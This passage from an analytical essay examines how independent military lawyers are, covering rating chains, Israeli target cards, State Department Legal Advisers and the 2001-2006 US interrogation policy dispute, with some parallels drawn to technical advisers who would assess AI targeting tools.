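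If Dinstein is right, commanders have a strong reason to seek a lawyer's "yes" in doubtful cases. They have less reason to ask in the worst cases, where they expect a "no" that would count against them at trial. A duty to consult would correct this, because commanders could no longer avoid an unwelcome answer by not asking.

### The technical channel

A military lawyer under pressure from a commander can ask another lawyer for advice. Army rules direct judge advocates who face an ethical problem to consult a "technical" legal superior. The Judge Advocates General head this line of legal supervision and recruit and train the lawyers, but they are outside the operational chain of command, which runs from the president through the secretary of defense to the commanders in the field. A senior lawyer in Washington can therefore tell a brigade lawyer that a reading of the law is wrong, but cannot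 order the brigade commander to do anything about it.

Cohen describes two weaknesses of this channel in *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*. First, commanders may regard the call as disloyal and fear that their closest advisers are going behind their backs. Second, the senior lawyer whom the adviser consults usually writes the adviser's performance report, and in many cases also advises the adviser's commander. An adviser who wants a second opinion on a difficult commander may therefore be asking someone who has to get along with that commander.

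A technical adviser would need the channel even more than a lawyer does, because a supplier may have given test results to only one headquarters, while lawyers at different headquarters can all read the same treaty. The rule would have to let advisers share those results, which suppliers may resist.

### Who writes the lawyer's report

Cohen's main argument concerns the rating chain. A rater judges an Army officer's performance, and a senior rater judges the officer's potential. For a lawyer who advises a unit on operations, the rater is the staff judge advocate and the senior rater is the unit's commander. The senior rater marks one of several boxes, the best of which is "Most Qualified". Cohen quotes an Army major who thinks this mark is probably the only part of the report that matters to promotion boards. Officers who get too few good marks must eventually leave the Army.

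Thus the person who receives the advice has the greatest influence on the adviser's career. The lawyer's professional superiors urge caution, while the commander may want somebody who will find a way to say yes. Cohen thinks this undermines the other protections. The commander can influence the advice without making threats, because the lawyer knows the commander will write their evaluation.

He proposes two changes. First, the Army would rewrite its professional conduct rules using language from the Military Justice Act of 1968, which bars commanders and their staff from preparing or reviewing reports on a military judge's performance as a judge. The new rules would also count career incentives as a "personal interest" that can create a conflict of interest. Second, senior lawyers would fill both positions in the rating chain.

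The Army has already stopped having commanders evaluate several other kinds of lawyer, as Cohen points out. The most recent are the special trial counsel, prosecutors who since reforms earlier this decade have decided whether to try sexual assault, murder and other serious offenses. In 2021, an independent commission found that too many commanders failed to respond fairly to allegations of sexual misconduct, and that victims and the public did not trust commanders with these cases. The Army's lead special trial counsel reports directly to the Secretary of the Army.

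| Army lawyer | Who supervises or appraises | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Military judge | The trial judiciary; commanders barred since 1968 | Decides points of law at trial |
| Special trial counsel | Lead special trial counsel | Decides whether to prosecute |
| Defense counsel | A defense service independent of local commanders | Represents the accused soldier |
| Lawyer advising a unit on operations | Staff judge advocate, then the unit's commander | Advises |
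| Staff judge advocate | Normally the senior commander, in both places | Advises, except for the written finding before a general court-martial |

Commanders have lost their say over lawyers who make decisions or may have to oppose them in court, but have kept it over lawyers who advise. The special trial counsel are therefore a weak precedent for Cohen's proposal. The reformers took the decision away from the commander and gave it to a lawyer, rather than making the commander's adviser more independent. A post that only advises cannot do that. Cohen thinks it is too early to judge whether the new office works.

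### How strong is Cohen's evidence?

Cohen's account of the structure is solid, because the Army's own regulations set out who writes which report. The evidence on the structure's effects is much weaker. The article opens with a fictional scene, loosely based on Cohen's own observations and an essay by Eric Liddick, a judge advocate. Cohen wrote the article as an Army captain at law school. He had served as an engineer officer, including in a Ranger battalion, and had seen units at war, but he had not yet held the adviser's post. He takes much of his account of commanders' attitudes from Liddick, one major's e-mail and an article on the lawyers who clear strikes. The claim that senior raters reward obedience comes from a critique of officer evaluation in general, not of lawyers' reports.

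These sources show that some lawyers felt pressure, but not how often lawyers softened their opinions or how many got worse evaluations for refusing to. They could understate or overstate the problem, because a lawyer who had happily adapted to a commander would be unlikely to write an essay about it, and so would one whose commander welcomed a refusal. *JAGs Alone Can't Defend Rule of Law* (Maurer, 2025) also argues that institutional obstacles keep lawyers in tactical units from preventing misuse of the military, but it does not measure the effect of pressure either. A better test would give the same doubtful target to lawyers of equal rank and experience, some rated by commanders and some only by other lawyers, and compare their answers.

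Some commanders describe the relationship differently. Baker and colleagues quote General Phil Breedlove, a former NATO commander, who said that whenever he took a new post, one of his first tasks was to build a relationship of "complete trust and confidence" with his lawyer. Generals who praise their lawyers in public are not neutral either, but his remark suggests that the reform might weaken this trust.

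Cohen admits that lawyers whom commanders no longer rate might respond less readily when needed or give needlessly strict advice, and that the staff might come to treat them as outsiders. He answers that judge advocates are professionals who will want to do well regardless of who rates them. But if that is true, they should also resist pressure from a commander who rates them, which weakens the case for reform. More likely, rating reports influence most people a little, in which case both the pressure from commanders who rate their lawyers and the danger Cohen dismisses are real.

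His proposals also have gaps. The staff judge advocate who would write the junior lawyer's report normally depends on the senior commander for both halves of his or her own report. Unless the change went all the way up the rating chain, the general would still influence the junior lawyer through the staff judge advocate. The rule on conflicts of interest has a different problem. Under the Army's existing rules, a lawyer may not represent the Army when a personal interest creates a serious enough conflict. If a career interest counted, a lawyer who feared a bad report would have to step aside, perhaps just when the commander needed an answer. The rule would make sense only after the Army had changed the rating chain.

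The Defense Department's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), a memo that Hegseth signed on March 11, appears to move in Cohen's direction. It requires rating chains to reflect that either the General Counsels or the Judge Advocates General control "all aspects of the execution of their legal functions". But it does not expressly remove commanders from the rating chain, and the Army could argue that it already complies, since a staff judge advocate rates each unit's lawyer. Putting lawyers under other lawyers also makes them only as independent as the lawyers at the top, and the General Counsels are political appointees.

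The memo recommends giving acquisition, contracts and intellectual property to the General Counsels and leaving operational law with the Judge Advocates General. At the regional headquarters that wants an AI targeting tool, one set of lawyers would deal with the supplier's duty to hand over its test records, and another with the tool's use against targets. Neither group would be responsible for judging the test results.

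### Advisers whose "no" is binding

Other countries organize military legal advice differently. In Germany, commanders' legal advisers are civilian officials. They do not compete with officers for military promotion, which removes some of the pressure Cohen describes, though they may have to work harder to get soldiers to listen to them.

Israel has gone furthest. *Attorneys at War*, by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favors close military ties between the United States and Israel, describes the army's international law department, which has about 20 lawyers and is part of the Military Advocate General's corps. They report only to more senior lawyers, and their legal positions bind commanders. For a planned strike, the staff fills in a "target card", and a lawyer must mark it as lawful before the attack can go ahead. The commander still makes the final decision and can decide against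 a strike that the lawyer has approved. Dinstein calls the lawyer's power a de facto veto and considers it unique to Israel.

The army used more than 4,000 such cards in the 50-day Gaza conflict of 2014, or about 80 a day. If the department's 20 lawyers had checked them all, each would have had about four a day on top of other work. The total is not evidence of how often a lawyer refused, or of how closely anyone read the cards. JINSA's account is based on two weeks with the unit and is plainly admiring, so it is better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how well it works. A former brigade commander told JINSA that most commanders had been skeptical of the lawyers ten years earlier, but that almost all now found them useful.

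Israel's Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war against Hezbollah, also criticized the system. It concluded that commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting and not spend crucial time consulting lawyers. Dinstein replied that the lawyers sit at large headquarters, where staff discussions take place anyway, and that commanders themselves often ask for the advice. The commission objected to the time taken in battle, so its objection applies much less to a veto on deploying AI.

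Even a binding legal opinion depends on facts somebody else supplies. JINSA describes an Israeli drone pilot watching five men in a field during the 2014 conflict. They seemed to be lifting a rocket launcher, and a fighter pilot had clearance to fire. Two seconds before release, the drone pilot looked again, saw that they were farmers with a hose, and called off the strike. A lawyer with a veto could not have learned from a target card that the men were farmers.

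Israeli commanders may have another reason to accept the lawyers' power. Dinstein told JINSA's writer that as long as the lawyers approve an action, commanders know they can blame the lawyers if it goes wrong. Even so, at least some commanders in Gaza cancelled strikes that the lawyers had approved, so they were still checking after the approval.

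## Interviews with military lawyers about their influence

Army regulations specify who appraises military lawyers, but it is harder to find out whether commanders listen to their advice. Several researchers have tried to do so by interviewing the lawyers.

### Dickinson's judge advocates

In 2007 Dickinson interviewed about twenty judge advocates, most of whom had served in Iraq or Afghanistan. She met some through the Army's law school and others by referral. Her 2010 article compares their accounts with the four conditions for effective compliance staff that she took from organizational theory.

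The lawyers told her that they cleared targets, revised rules of engagement and retrained troops after incidents. Some had also reported problems outside the commander's chain. Changes to the rules are easier to check than advice on individual strikes. New rules are written and dated, so a researcher with access to the files could compare what happened before and after, but a conversation in which a lawyer talks a commander out of a strike may leave no trace. New rules also have a wider effect than stopping one strike. If a lawyer gets soldiers to signal earlier to approaching cars, that affects every checkpoint in the brigade.

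Dickinson thought the accounts fitted her conditions well. The lawyers worked among troops in combat and consulted commanders daily. They had largely adopted the law's values and could turn to senior lawyers. Since they also advised on investigations and punishment, soldiers had a practical reason to take them seriously.

But every lawyer Dickinson interviewed belonged to an organization that met all four conditions, at least on paper, so the interviews cannot show which condition mattered. She also contrasted the military with private military contractors, whose firms lack much of this structure, and argued that using them puts the military's values at risk. The comparison helps a little, but contractors also differ from soldiers in pay, recruitment and legal liability.

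She warned that the lawyers' accounts might be self-serving. The lawyers did not always succeed, and she thought it would be simplistic to conclude from their stories that the US military always obeys the law. She concluded that lawyers on the battlefield can make lawful decisions more likely. Recruiting interviewees by referral probably made the accounts more favorable, as it did for Chambliss and Wilkins.

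### Ten lawyers at the State Department

The State Department's Legal Adviser heads an office of more than 170 lawyers, and virtually no major foreign policy decision goes ahead without its clearance. *International Law in Crisis* (Scharf, 2009) describes a one-day meeting that Scharf held in Washington in 2004 with eight former Legal Advisers. Two more later answered his questions by e-mail. Together, the ten served every president from Carter to George W. Bush.

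Scharf, who had worked in the office, asked each of the eight about the three most important crises of their own time there. He wanted hard cases because two law professors, Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, had argued that states follow international law only when it suits them. Any influence the lawyers had of their own would show up when the government wanted to do something the law forbade.

The advisers described several cases in which officials followed their office's legal advice. Roberts Owen said that during the Iranian hostage crisis the Carter administration decided not to use force against Iran's embassy in Washington, after Secretary of State Cyrus Vance accepted the office's advice that Iran's wrongdoing would not justify American wrongdoing. In 1994 Conrad Harper's office advised that giving Peru's air force live intelligence on aircraft broke the treaty on civil aviation, and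 officials reluctantly stopped sharing it.

Abe Sofaer's case from the Reagan years is the most useful for a technical adviser. In 1985 Libya had supplied passports to terrorists who attacked passengers at the Rome and Vienna airports, and Sofaer persuaded the administration not to strike back. He objected that the United States had not yet said publicly that it would attack states that supported terrorists, and that it had not exhausted its other options. The following year, after the government had dealt with both objections and terrorists had bombed a disco in Germany, American aircraft attacked Libya with Sofaer's full support. Sofaer had objected by naming what the government needed to do before a strike. An adviser who wants two weeks of winter trials before a headquarters uses a targeting tool is objecting in the same way. If the trials go well and the system is approved, anyone who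 measures influence by counting refusals will miss the adviser's effect.

It is hard to tell how much the law mattered in these cases. Vance later resigned over the military attempt to rescue the hostages, so he might have ruled out force against the embassy whatever his lawyers said. The evidence is even less clear in the case of the *Achille Lauro* cruise ship hijackers, who were leaving Egypt on an airliner in 1985. Scharf writes that Reagan followed the office's advice when he sent fighters to divert the plane but did not authorize them to use force if it did not comply. In *Shaping Foreign Policy in Times of Crisis*, a review of the book that later published the advisers' full accounts, Daskal reports that Sofaer explained the decision not to shoot as deference to a deal Egypt had already made with the hijackers. Both reasons may have counted, but deference to the deal would not show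 that the lawyers had influence.

Daskal, a former government lawyer, also thought that the book's editors emphasized cases in which law constrained officials and played down those in which lawyers shaped the law to fit a decision. One of the lawyers, for example, described developing arguments for the invasion of Grenada, which the administration had already planned. Scharf concedes much of this. The advisers were recalling events from years before, they chose which crises to discuss, and he chose which quotations to print.

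Interviews have one advantage over documents: they can reveal advice that was given privately. Sofaer recalled that he had privately advised Reagan to keep to a narrow reading of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which would have prevented some tests of missile defenses. The administration rejected his advice and assigned him to make the legal case for the broad reading. A historian with only the public record would think he had always favored the broad reading.

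Most of the advisers seemed comfortable with this change of role. Michael Matheson described the job as giving legal advice before a decision and the best possible legal defense after it. The same change would be risky for a technical adviser, because the supplier will update the system, and someone who has spent six months defending it in public would find it hard to report that the new version is worse.

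The lawyers disagreed about whom they served. During the Iran-Contra affair, Secretary of State George Shultz asked Sofaer whose lawyer he was, and Sofaer answered that he was the president's. Others said their client was the Secretary, or that they ultimately owed their duty to the public. Matheson compared the lawyer to an intelligence officer, who must give the best assessment of the facts regardless of what superiors want to hear. That comparison suits a technical adviser well, but it does not settle who else should hear the assessment if the commander ignores it.

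### Decisions taken without the lawyers

The advisers also named decisions from which officials had deliberately excluded their office. These included the mining of Nicaragua's harbors in the 1980s, the arming of the Contra rebels there, the 1990 abduction of a Mexican doctor, Humberto Alvarez-Machain, and the treatment of detainees after September 11, 2001. Davis Robinson, Reagan's first Legal Adviser, said officials think the lawyers will probably say no, will take forever, and "will run away with your store".

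Sofaer saw a "strong correlation" between disastrous policies and failure to consult the lawyers. He may be right, but people ask who was consulted mainly when something has gone wrong, so cases where officials bypassed the lawyers and things went well are easy to forget. Daskal also notes that officials who respect international law tend to consult their lawyers, while those who see it as a nuisance tend to exclude them. Consultation and lawful conduct would therefore be correlated even if the lawyers' advice had no effect.

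Britain has a simple rule to stop officials from bypassing legal advisers in this way. In 1956 its government cut the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser out of the decision to invade Suez. Sir Franklin Berman, who later held the post, told Scharf that any paper proposing a policy must now include either a statement that the legal advisers have been consulted or an analysis of the legal questions. A senior official or minister will send back a paper that has neither. The former American advisers wanted a similar requirement. The rule would be easy to copy for decisions about AI systems, because an official who cannot understand a test report can still see that the technical adviser's paragraph is missing.

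The British rule does not stop an official from asking for advice and then disregarding it. In 2003 Elizabeth Wilmshurst, the deputy legal adviser, wrote that the planned invasion of Iraq would be unlawful. The government went ahead and she resigned. Ten years earlier the State Department's lawyers had advised in writing that the evidence was enough to conclude that genocide was taking place in Bosnia, and the Secretary of State still refused to use the word. Harper, then the Legal Adviser, had made his view clear but accepted that the choice was not his. None of the ten said they had ever seriously considered resigning over rejected advice or being left out.

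### When legal advice widens the list of targets

Dickinson and Scharf mainly looked for occasions when lawyers held officials back. The geographer Craig Jones also asked what lawyers help armies to do. His book *The war lawyers* (Oxford University Press, 2020) grew out of doctoral research that drew on more than 50 interviews with American and Israeli military lawyers and the officers who plan and carry out strikes. He found that lawyers were extensively involved in targeting and that they used the law to minimize violence, but also to "enable, legitimise and sometimes even extend it". According to *New Book* (2021), a notice from ISRF, a foundation that gave Jones a fellowship, he also claims that the exchange of legal ideas between the United States and Israel has expanded what counts as a legitimate target.

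Legal advice can widen the range of targets. A commander who is unsure whether a strike is lawful may hold back, and a lawyer's approval removes the doubt. One lawyer told Jones he was like a chaplain, because commanders wanted moral absolution from him as well as legal advice. Another thought his advice should "maximise the space for the commander to make a decision". Lawyers who gave unwelcome advice were often told to stay in their lane.

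The lawyers had partly chosen this role. Many officers came home from Vietnam believing that legal and political restrictions had lost them the war, and military lawyers worried that commanders had come to fear international law. In *Inside the Kill Chain* (Levin and Jones 2024), an interview about the book, Jones argues that the lawyers coined the term "operational law" to distance themselves from international law's reputation, and that they taught commanders what the law permits as well as what it forbids. Lawyers began to describe law as a "force multiplier". This gave them a reason to keep finding legal ways to do what commanders wanted. It probably also helped them into the operations room, since commanders have more use for an adviser who can tell them how to do something.

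Israel's lawyers, whose opinions bind commanders and who report only to other lawyers, did more than reassure. Daniel Reisner, who headed the army's international law department, came to see the second Palestinian uprising, which began in 2000, as a relationship of war. This allowed the army to use deadly force that peacetime rules forbid. He told Jones that one evening he made up the name "armed conflict short of war" for the new situation. Gregory (2021), in *Book Review*, adds that the United States and Britain later adopted such Israeli legal ideas to justify their own targeted killings. He also quotes Reisner on how law changes: "if you do something for long enough, the world will accept it".

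These advisers had very strong standing by the usual tests. Their independence protected them from a brigade commander who wanted a particular answer, but it could not correct a view held by the head of their own department. Technical advisers with their own hierarchy could have the same problem, for instance if they agreed among themselves that missing one vehicle in ten is normal for such tools.

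David Kennedy, a Harvard law professor, had made a broader argument in *Of War and Law* (2006). He thought law had become part of war rather than an outside limit on it. Generals, governments and humanitarian critics all now argue in the same terms, such as whether an attack was necessary and proportionate, and the terms are loose enough to support any of their positions. An army that argues well gains legitimacy, so the law becomes one of its strategic assets. Kennedy worried most that if commanders asked only whether a strike was lawful, and lawyers answered only that question, nobody might feel responsible for the decision to kill.

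The 1991 bombing of the Al Firdos bunker, which killed at least 408 civilians, shows what he meant. According to Levin and Jones, General Merrill McPeak, a former Air Force chief of staff, still defended the attack thirty years later, saying the bunker was "a legitimate military target".

Three replies weaken the argument without refuting it. First, a lawyer who tells a hesitant commander that a lawful strike is lawful has given correct advice, and showing that the strike should not have happened takes a separate argument. Second, the argument depends on what modern warfare is compared with. Jones himself grants that armies now seldom destroy whole cities, as they did in the Second World War, when bombs could land a mile from the target. Third, some rules leave less room for interpretation than others. The former Legal Advisers told Scharf that they were more willing to object when a rule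 was clear, well established and widely accepted, and when a court might rule on it. Kennedy's argument is strong for proportionality, where a commander weighs civilian deaths against military advantage, and much weaker for the ban on killing prisoners.

A technical adviser who must say whether a system is "fit for purpose" has a looser standard to apply, because almost any system can pass if the purpose is vague enough. The adviser's clearance would then make it easier to use the system for things nobody had tested.

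### What the lawyers could not have known

Lawyers can report the strikes they stopped, but not how many there would have been without them. Suppose a headquarters staff proposes 90 strikes in one month. The lawyer objects to 6, the commander drops them, and 84 go ahead. The lawyer can truthfully tell an interviewer that he stopped 6 strikes, but his presence may have prevented more than that, or even increased the total. Without a lawyer, the staff might have proposed 100, including some they thought too doubtful to put forward with a lawyer there. If the commander had dropped 4 of these unprompted, 96 would have gone ahead, so having a lawyer prevented 12. Alternatively, a commander nervous about the law might have approved only 75 without a lawyer to reassure him, in which case having a lawyer added 9.

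Lawyers can also give honest accounts based on false evidence. *This is who we are* (Trew, 2025) discusses the report of an Australian inquiry, which found credible evidence of 23 incidents between 2005 and 2016 in which special forces soldiers in Afghanistan unlawfully killed people who were not fighting, or directed others to do so. Some soldiers carried spare weapons and radios to place beside the bodies for photographs. A lawyer who reviewed those photographs would have seen what looked like a lawful killing, and could in good faith have told Dickinson or Jones that it was lawful. The soldiers had legal advice. None of them claimed to have thought the killings lawful, and their unit regarded many of the rules as wrong and looked for ways around them. Trew, a legal adviser at the British Red Cross, concludes that law is necessary but probably not enough without the right culture in a unit.

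Measuring outcomes would avoid some of these problems. Jones cites a Human Rights Watch study that found that time-sensitive strikes, those against targets that may soon move, tend to kill more civilians than strikes planned in advance. His own interviews showed that lawyers have little part in time-sensitive strikes, and sometimes none. This pattern would be expected if lawyers save lives, but hurried strikes also leave less time to watch the target, check the intelligence and choose a smaller bomb, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of lawyers from the effect of having more time.

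Greater knowledge of the law would not have prevented every mistake either. When an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 30 people, the crew believed they were firing at a different building that insurgents had taken over. Trew reports that military investigators found the crew did not stop to question the target when what they saw did not match its description. Equipment had malfunctioned, and headquarters had given the crew a mission that seems to have been beyond their competence. He doubts that knowing more law would have helped. Someone whose job was to ask whether this crew and this equipment were ready for the mission might have done more to prevent the attack.

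The Army's reorganization offers a better test of lawyers' effect, because brigades converted, and got their own legal sections, at different times. A researcher could compare civilian casualties in brigades that already had the new section with those in brigades still waiting for one, in the same province and the same months. Both kinds of brigade would need to have recorded casualties in the same way. The researcher would also have to account for the other changes that came with conversion, since the lawyers were only a small part of it.

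## Case history: detention and interrogation, 2001 to 2006

Military lawyers' memories of their own influence are hard to check, but many of the memos from one long dispute are now public. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US leaders had to decide how to try suspected terrorists and how harshly to question them, and many senior military lawyers opposed what they chose. In *Statement for the Record*, Mora (2004), the Navy's General Counsel, gave his service's inspector general an account, with dates, of the argument inside the Pentagon. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) drew on more than 200,000 pages of documents and over 70 interviews. Neither source is neutral. Mora wrote after the scandal over Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, when it helped to have been an objector. In *Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody*, Levin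 (2009), the committee's chairman, presented its report to the Senate as a condemnation of the Bush administration's policies.

### An order written without the lawyers

On November 13, 2001, President Bush ordered the creation of military commissions, special courts for suspected terrorists. The administration lawyers who drafted the order barely consulted military lawyers. Some judge advocates wanted to use ordinary courts-martial instead. Sulmasy and Yoo (2007) acknowledge this in *Challenges to Civilian Control of the Military*, an article that mostly blames military lawyers for resisting civilian policy.

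The administration bypassed military lawyers on the subject they knew best, though the decision could have waited a few weeks. In June 2006 the Supreme Court held that the military commissions violated Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions, which sets minimum standards for the treatment of prisoners. No commission had completed a trial by then. Better consultation might not have changed the outcome, because the president could have gone ahead against the lawyers' advice.

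In February 2002, after what Sulmasy and Yoo call extensive debate, President Bush decided that the Geneva Conventions did not apply to the conflict with al Qaeda and that Taliban prisoners were not prisoners of war. Senior judge advocates reportedly opposed the decision. Bush's order still promised humane treatment, but only as a matter of policy. Interrogators lost the fixed rules they had trained under.

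### The brief from Guantánamo

The harsher methods came from a course that teaches some US military personnel to resist interrogation by exposing them to mild versions of what a lawless enemy might do, such as stripping, hooding and painful "stress positions". The instructors based part of the course on Chinese methods from the Korean War that were meant to produce false confessions. In July 2002 a Defense Department lawyer asked the agency that oversees the course for a list of its techniques, to "reverse engineer" them.

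That September, interrogators and behavioral scientists from the prison at Guantánamo Bay attended training run by the course's instructors. Two of the scientists then drafted a proposal for new techniques. One told the committee that pressure to get tougher was growing, and that a memo without coercive methods "wasn't going to go very far". This is close to a pure case of capture among technical specialists.

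Their proposal also used experience from the course to justify methods for prisoners. Students on the course volunteer, go through medical screening, and can stop an exercise with a code phrase, none of which a prisoner can do. The course had also never aimed to get accurate information from anyone. The deputy commander of the criminal investigators at Guantánamo raised this objection, but nobody with authority over the request had to answer it.

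On October 11, 2002, Major General Michael Dunlavey, who commanded the intelligence task force at Guantánamo, asked for permission to use 18 techniques, some of them taken from the course. His staff judge advocate, Lieutenant Colonel Diane Beaver, supplied a legal brief that found them lawful. By Mora's summary, she accepted that torture was illegal but argued that interrogators could treat prisoners cruelly with little legal risk, since no law forbade it there, no court could hear a complaint, and defenses such as necessity would protect them. Mora called the brief incompetent, and the committee found it "profoundly in error and legally insufficient".

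Beaver gave Dunlavey, her commander, the approval he wanted, which looks like capture but may have other explanations. She expected more senior lawyers to carry out a broader review, so she may have thought of her brief as a first draft. She had also heard the permissive view from people with more authority. Nine days before her brief, a CIA lawyer told a meeting at Guantánamo that the torture statute was vague, and added, "If the detainee dies you're doing it wrong." His account resembled a Justice Department opinion of August 1, which held that physical pain amounted to torture only if it was as intense as the pain of organ failure or death. Removing Dunlavey from Beaver's rating chain would not have protected her from that influence.

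### Five replies and a one-page memo

The staff of the Joint Chiefs asked the services for their views and received replies in early November. The Army called the request "legally insufficient". The Marine Corps warned that several techniques arguably broke federal law, and the Air Force had serious concerns about many of them. The criminal investigators' chief legal adviser thought that interrogators could face charges under the military's own code. The Navy's reply was milder. According to Mora, a captain on the naval staff agreed to the request on condition that a more detailed review followed, and neither Mora nor Rear Admiral Michael Lohr, the Navy's Judge Advocate General, saw the reply.

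Captain Jane Dalton, the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, started the thorough review that the services wanted. She testified that the chairman, General Richard Myers, then told her to stop. Myers said that William Haynes, the Defense Department's General Counsel, wanted the review stopped, partly out of concern that people would see the request and the services' analysis of it. This was the only time anyone had told her to stop analyzing a request. Neither man remembered giving the instruction, but neither disputed her account.

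On November 27, Haynes sent Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld a one-page memo that recommended approving 15 of the 18 techniques and did not address the services' objections. Haynes later cited only one written legal opinion in support, Beaver's. He testified that he had not known about the services' memos, then said he was not sure. Dalton said Haynes had known of their concerns. Rumsfeld signed the memo on December 2 and added a note asking why interrogators could make prisoners stand for only four hours, when he stood for eight to ten hours a day. By then the interrogation of Mohammed al-Khatani, a prisoner whom officials linked to the September 11 plot, had been going on for nine days.

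One lawyer's approval was enough, even though others had not given in. Suppose six lawyers review an unlawful plan, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing it. An official who can consult all six and cite whichever opinion suits has a 47 percent chance of getting a clearance, compared with 10 percent for an official who must rely on one particular lawyer. Adding advisers therefore makes a bad approval more likely unless a rule requires the official to respond to those who object.

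### Mora's unsigned memo

Mora was a civilian political appointee, and interrogation at Guantánamo was not his responsibility. He learned of the abuse because he oversaw the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, whose agents had heard about it and seen some of the interrogation logs. On December 17 the service's director asked him whether he wanted to know more.

The next day the service's chief psychologist, Michael Gelles, explained why interrogators would not stay within the written limits. If a prisoner was told to stand but lay down, someone would probably have to use force to get him up. Interrogators who think that some force works also tend to conclude that more will work better. Gelles called this escalation "force drift". A lawyer who read only the list of approved techniques might well have missed this risk.

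On December 20 Mora told Haynes that some of the techniques could amount to torture, alone or in combination. He asked whether the authority to deprive prisoners of light would allow interrogators to lock a man in a dark cell for a month. He left confident that Rumsfeld had signed the approval through an oversight and that Haynes would have it withdrawn. But when Mora returned from vacation in January, the mistreatment was continuing. He met Haynes again on January 9 and warned that Rumsfeld could lose his job over the policy.

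On January 15, Mora sent Haynes a draft memo calling most of the techniques unlawful, and told him he would sign it late that afternoon unless he heard that Rumsfeld was suspending them. Rumsfeld suspended them within hours. Haynes had said on January 10 that changes might come the following week, so the threat may only have brought the decision forward. Still, 26 days of talking had not stopped the interrogations, which makes this episode the best evidence in the dispute for a right to put advice on file. Mora's post did not formally give him that right, but he was senior enough to write to Haynes and expect a reply.

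Mora had also warned that evidence of the abuse would damage the military commissions. In May 2008 the official in charge of them dismissed the charges against Khatani. In January 2009 she told The Washington Post that she had not sent him to trial because his treatment had amounted to torture.

### The opinion that prevailed

When Rumsfeld suspended the techniques, he also set up a working group of lawyers and other officials from across the department to recommend new rules. Mary Walker, the Air Force's General Counsel, led it. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, gave the group a draft opinion by John Yoo, one of its deputies. In the final version, dated March 14, 2003, Yoo wrote that the federal torture law and other criminal laws did not apply to certain military interrogations. Mora thought the opinion's reasoning was much like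 Beaver's, but more sophisticated and, because it was binding, far more dangerous.

The group's leaders began to reject contributions that conflicted with the draft. When Mora warned Walker that the draft was fundamentally wrong, she replied that she disagreed and believed Haynes did too. On February 6 Mora asked Yoo whether the president could order torture, and Yoo said yes. He added that Mora's view was a matter of legal policy, which the administration might want to discuss, but was not the law. Mora asked where he could have that discussion, and Yoo did not know.

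The senior uniformed lawyers put their objections in writing. On February 5 Major General Jack Rives, the Air Force's deputy Judge Advocate General, advised that the more extreme techniques violated domestic criminal law and the military code, and would expose interrogators and their commanders to prosecution. Brigadier General Kevin Sandkuhler, the Marine Corps' senior lawyer, wrote on February 27 that the Justice Department did not represent the services, and that its opinion did not reflect concern for service members. On March 3 Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's Judge Advocate General, warned that questionable techniques would set a new standard for acceptable practice and put captured Americans at greater risk.

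These arguments were both legal and practical, which made it easier for opponents to call them policy rather than law. They did not change the group's conclusions. The final report recommended hooding, sleep deprivation, removal of clothing, the use of dogs, and slaps to the face and stomach. Nobody sent it to the Navy's lawyers for clearance. The last draft in Mora's files was dated March 2, and until May 2004 he believed the group had never finished its report.

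On April 16, 2003, Rumsfeld approved 24 techniques in a memo that did not mention many of the harshest ones on the group's list. The lawyers' objections may have influenced him, though they had not influenced the report. But he also invited commanders to request additional techniques for particular prisoners, and in August he approved a plan for Mohamedou Ould Slahi that apparently included hooding and sensory deprivation. In July 2004 Mora was still confident that the abuse at Guantánamo had ended in January 2003, because the naval investigators he relied on had given him no new reports.

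Withdrawing an approval may do little unless someone also tracks down the copies. The December approval still had effects elsewhere after Rumsfeld canceled it. A copy had reached Afghanistan, where interrogators learned of the techniques. On January 24, 2003, nine days after the cancellation, the staff judge advocate of the task force there wrote a memo recommending the removal of clothing. Similar methods later appeared in the rules of a special operations unit in Iraq, and an officer at Abu Ghraib proposed adopting those rules there almost unchanged.

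### Photographs, a statute and a manual

Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in 2003, read Yoo's opinion and withdrew it that December. He was a new appointee in the same administration, and the opinion he withdrew had come from his own office and had overridden the military's lawyers. The public learned of this only after the photographs from Abu Ghraib appeared in April 2004. Some of the memos leaked, and the Justice Department announced in June that it was abandoning its earlier advice.

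In July 2005, Senator Lindsey Graham, a judge advocate in the Air Force Reserve, placed the uniformed lawyers' 2003 memos in the Congressional Record. In October the Senate voted 90 to 9 for an amendment by Senator John McCain, which became part of the Detainee Treatment Act in December. The act banned cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment of anyone in US custody anywhere and limited interrogations in Defense Department facilities to the techniques in the Army's field manual.

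The new manual, issued in September 2006, expressly prohibited hooding, forced nudity, waterboarding and the use of dogs. Under the act and the manual, interrogators had to follow limits that Congress and the Army had set in advance, and officials no longer judged each request separately. A defense secretary could no longer add techniques by signing a one-page memo, although the Army could still rewrite the manual. The manual did not bind the CIA until 2009.

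### Resilience or failure

Dickinson saw the lawyers' resistance as a sign that the military's legal culture was resilient, at least at the margins. Several episodes support her view. In September 2003 the staff judge advocate at the command above the training agency raised concerns about the agency's work in interrogations, and the command began to limit that work. That same month the US commander in Iraq approved stress positions and dogs. Lawyers at his higher headquarters objected, and he removed many of the harsh techniques four weeks later, though unclear wording about dogs still caused confusion.

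The safeguard arguably failed, because lawyers were supposed to stop an unlawful order before anyone carried it out, and interrogators carried this one out. The committee concluded that Rumsfeld's approval was a direct cause of abuse at Guantánamo. Officials left out or overruled the services' lawyers at each decisive moment, and the suspension of that approval in January 2003 depended on a civilian who had heard about the abuse by chance.

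Judged by the decisions themselves, the case is better read as a failure. But the written objections were useful later, when senators could see that the services' own lawyers had called the techniques illegal two years earlier. If the lawyers had objected only in conversation, the record would have consisted mostly of Haynes's uncertain memory.

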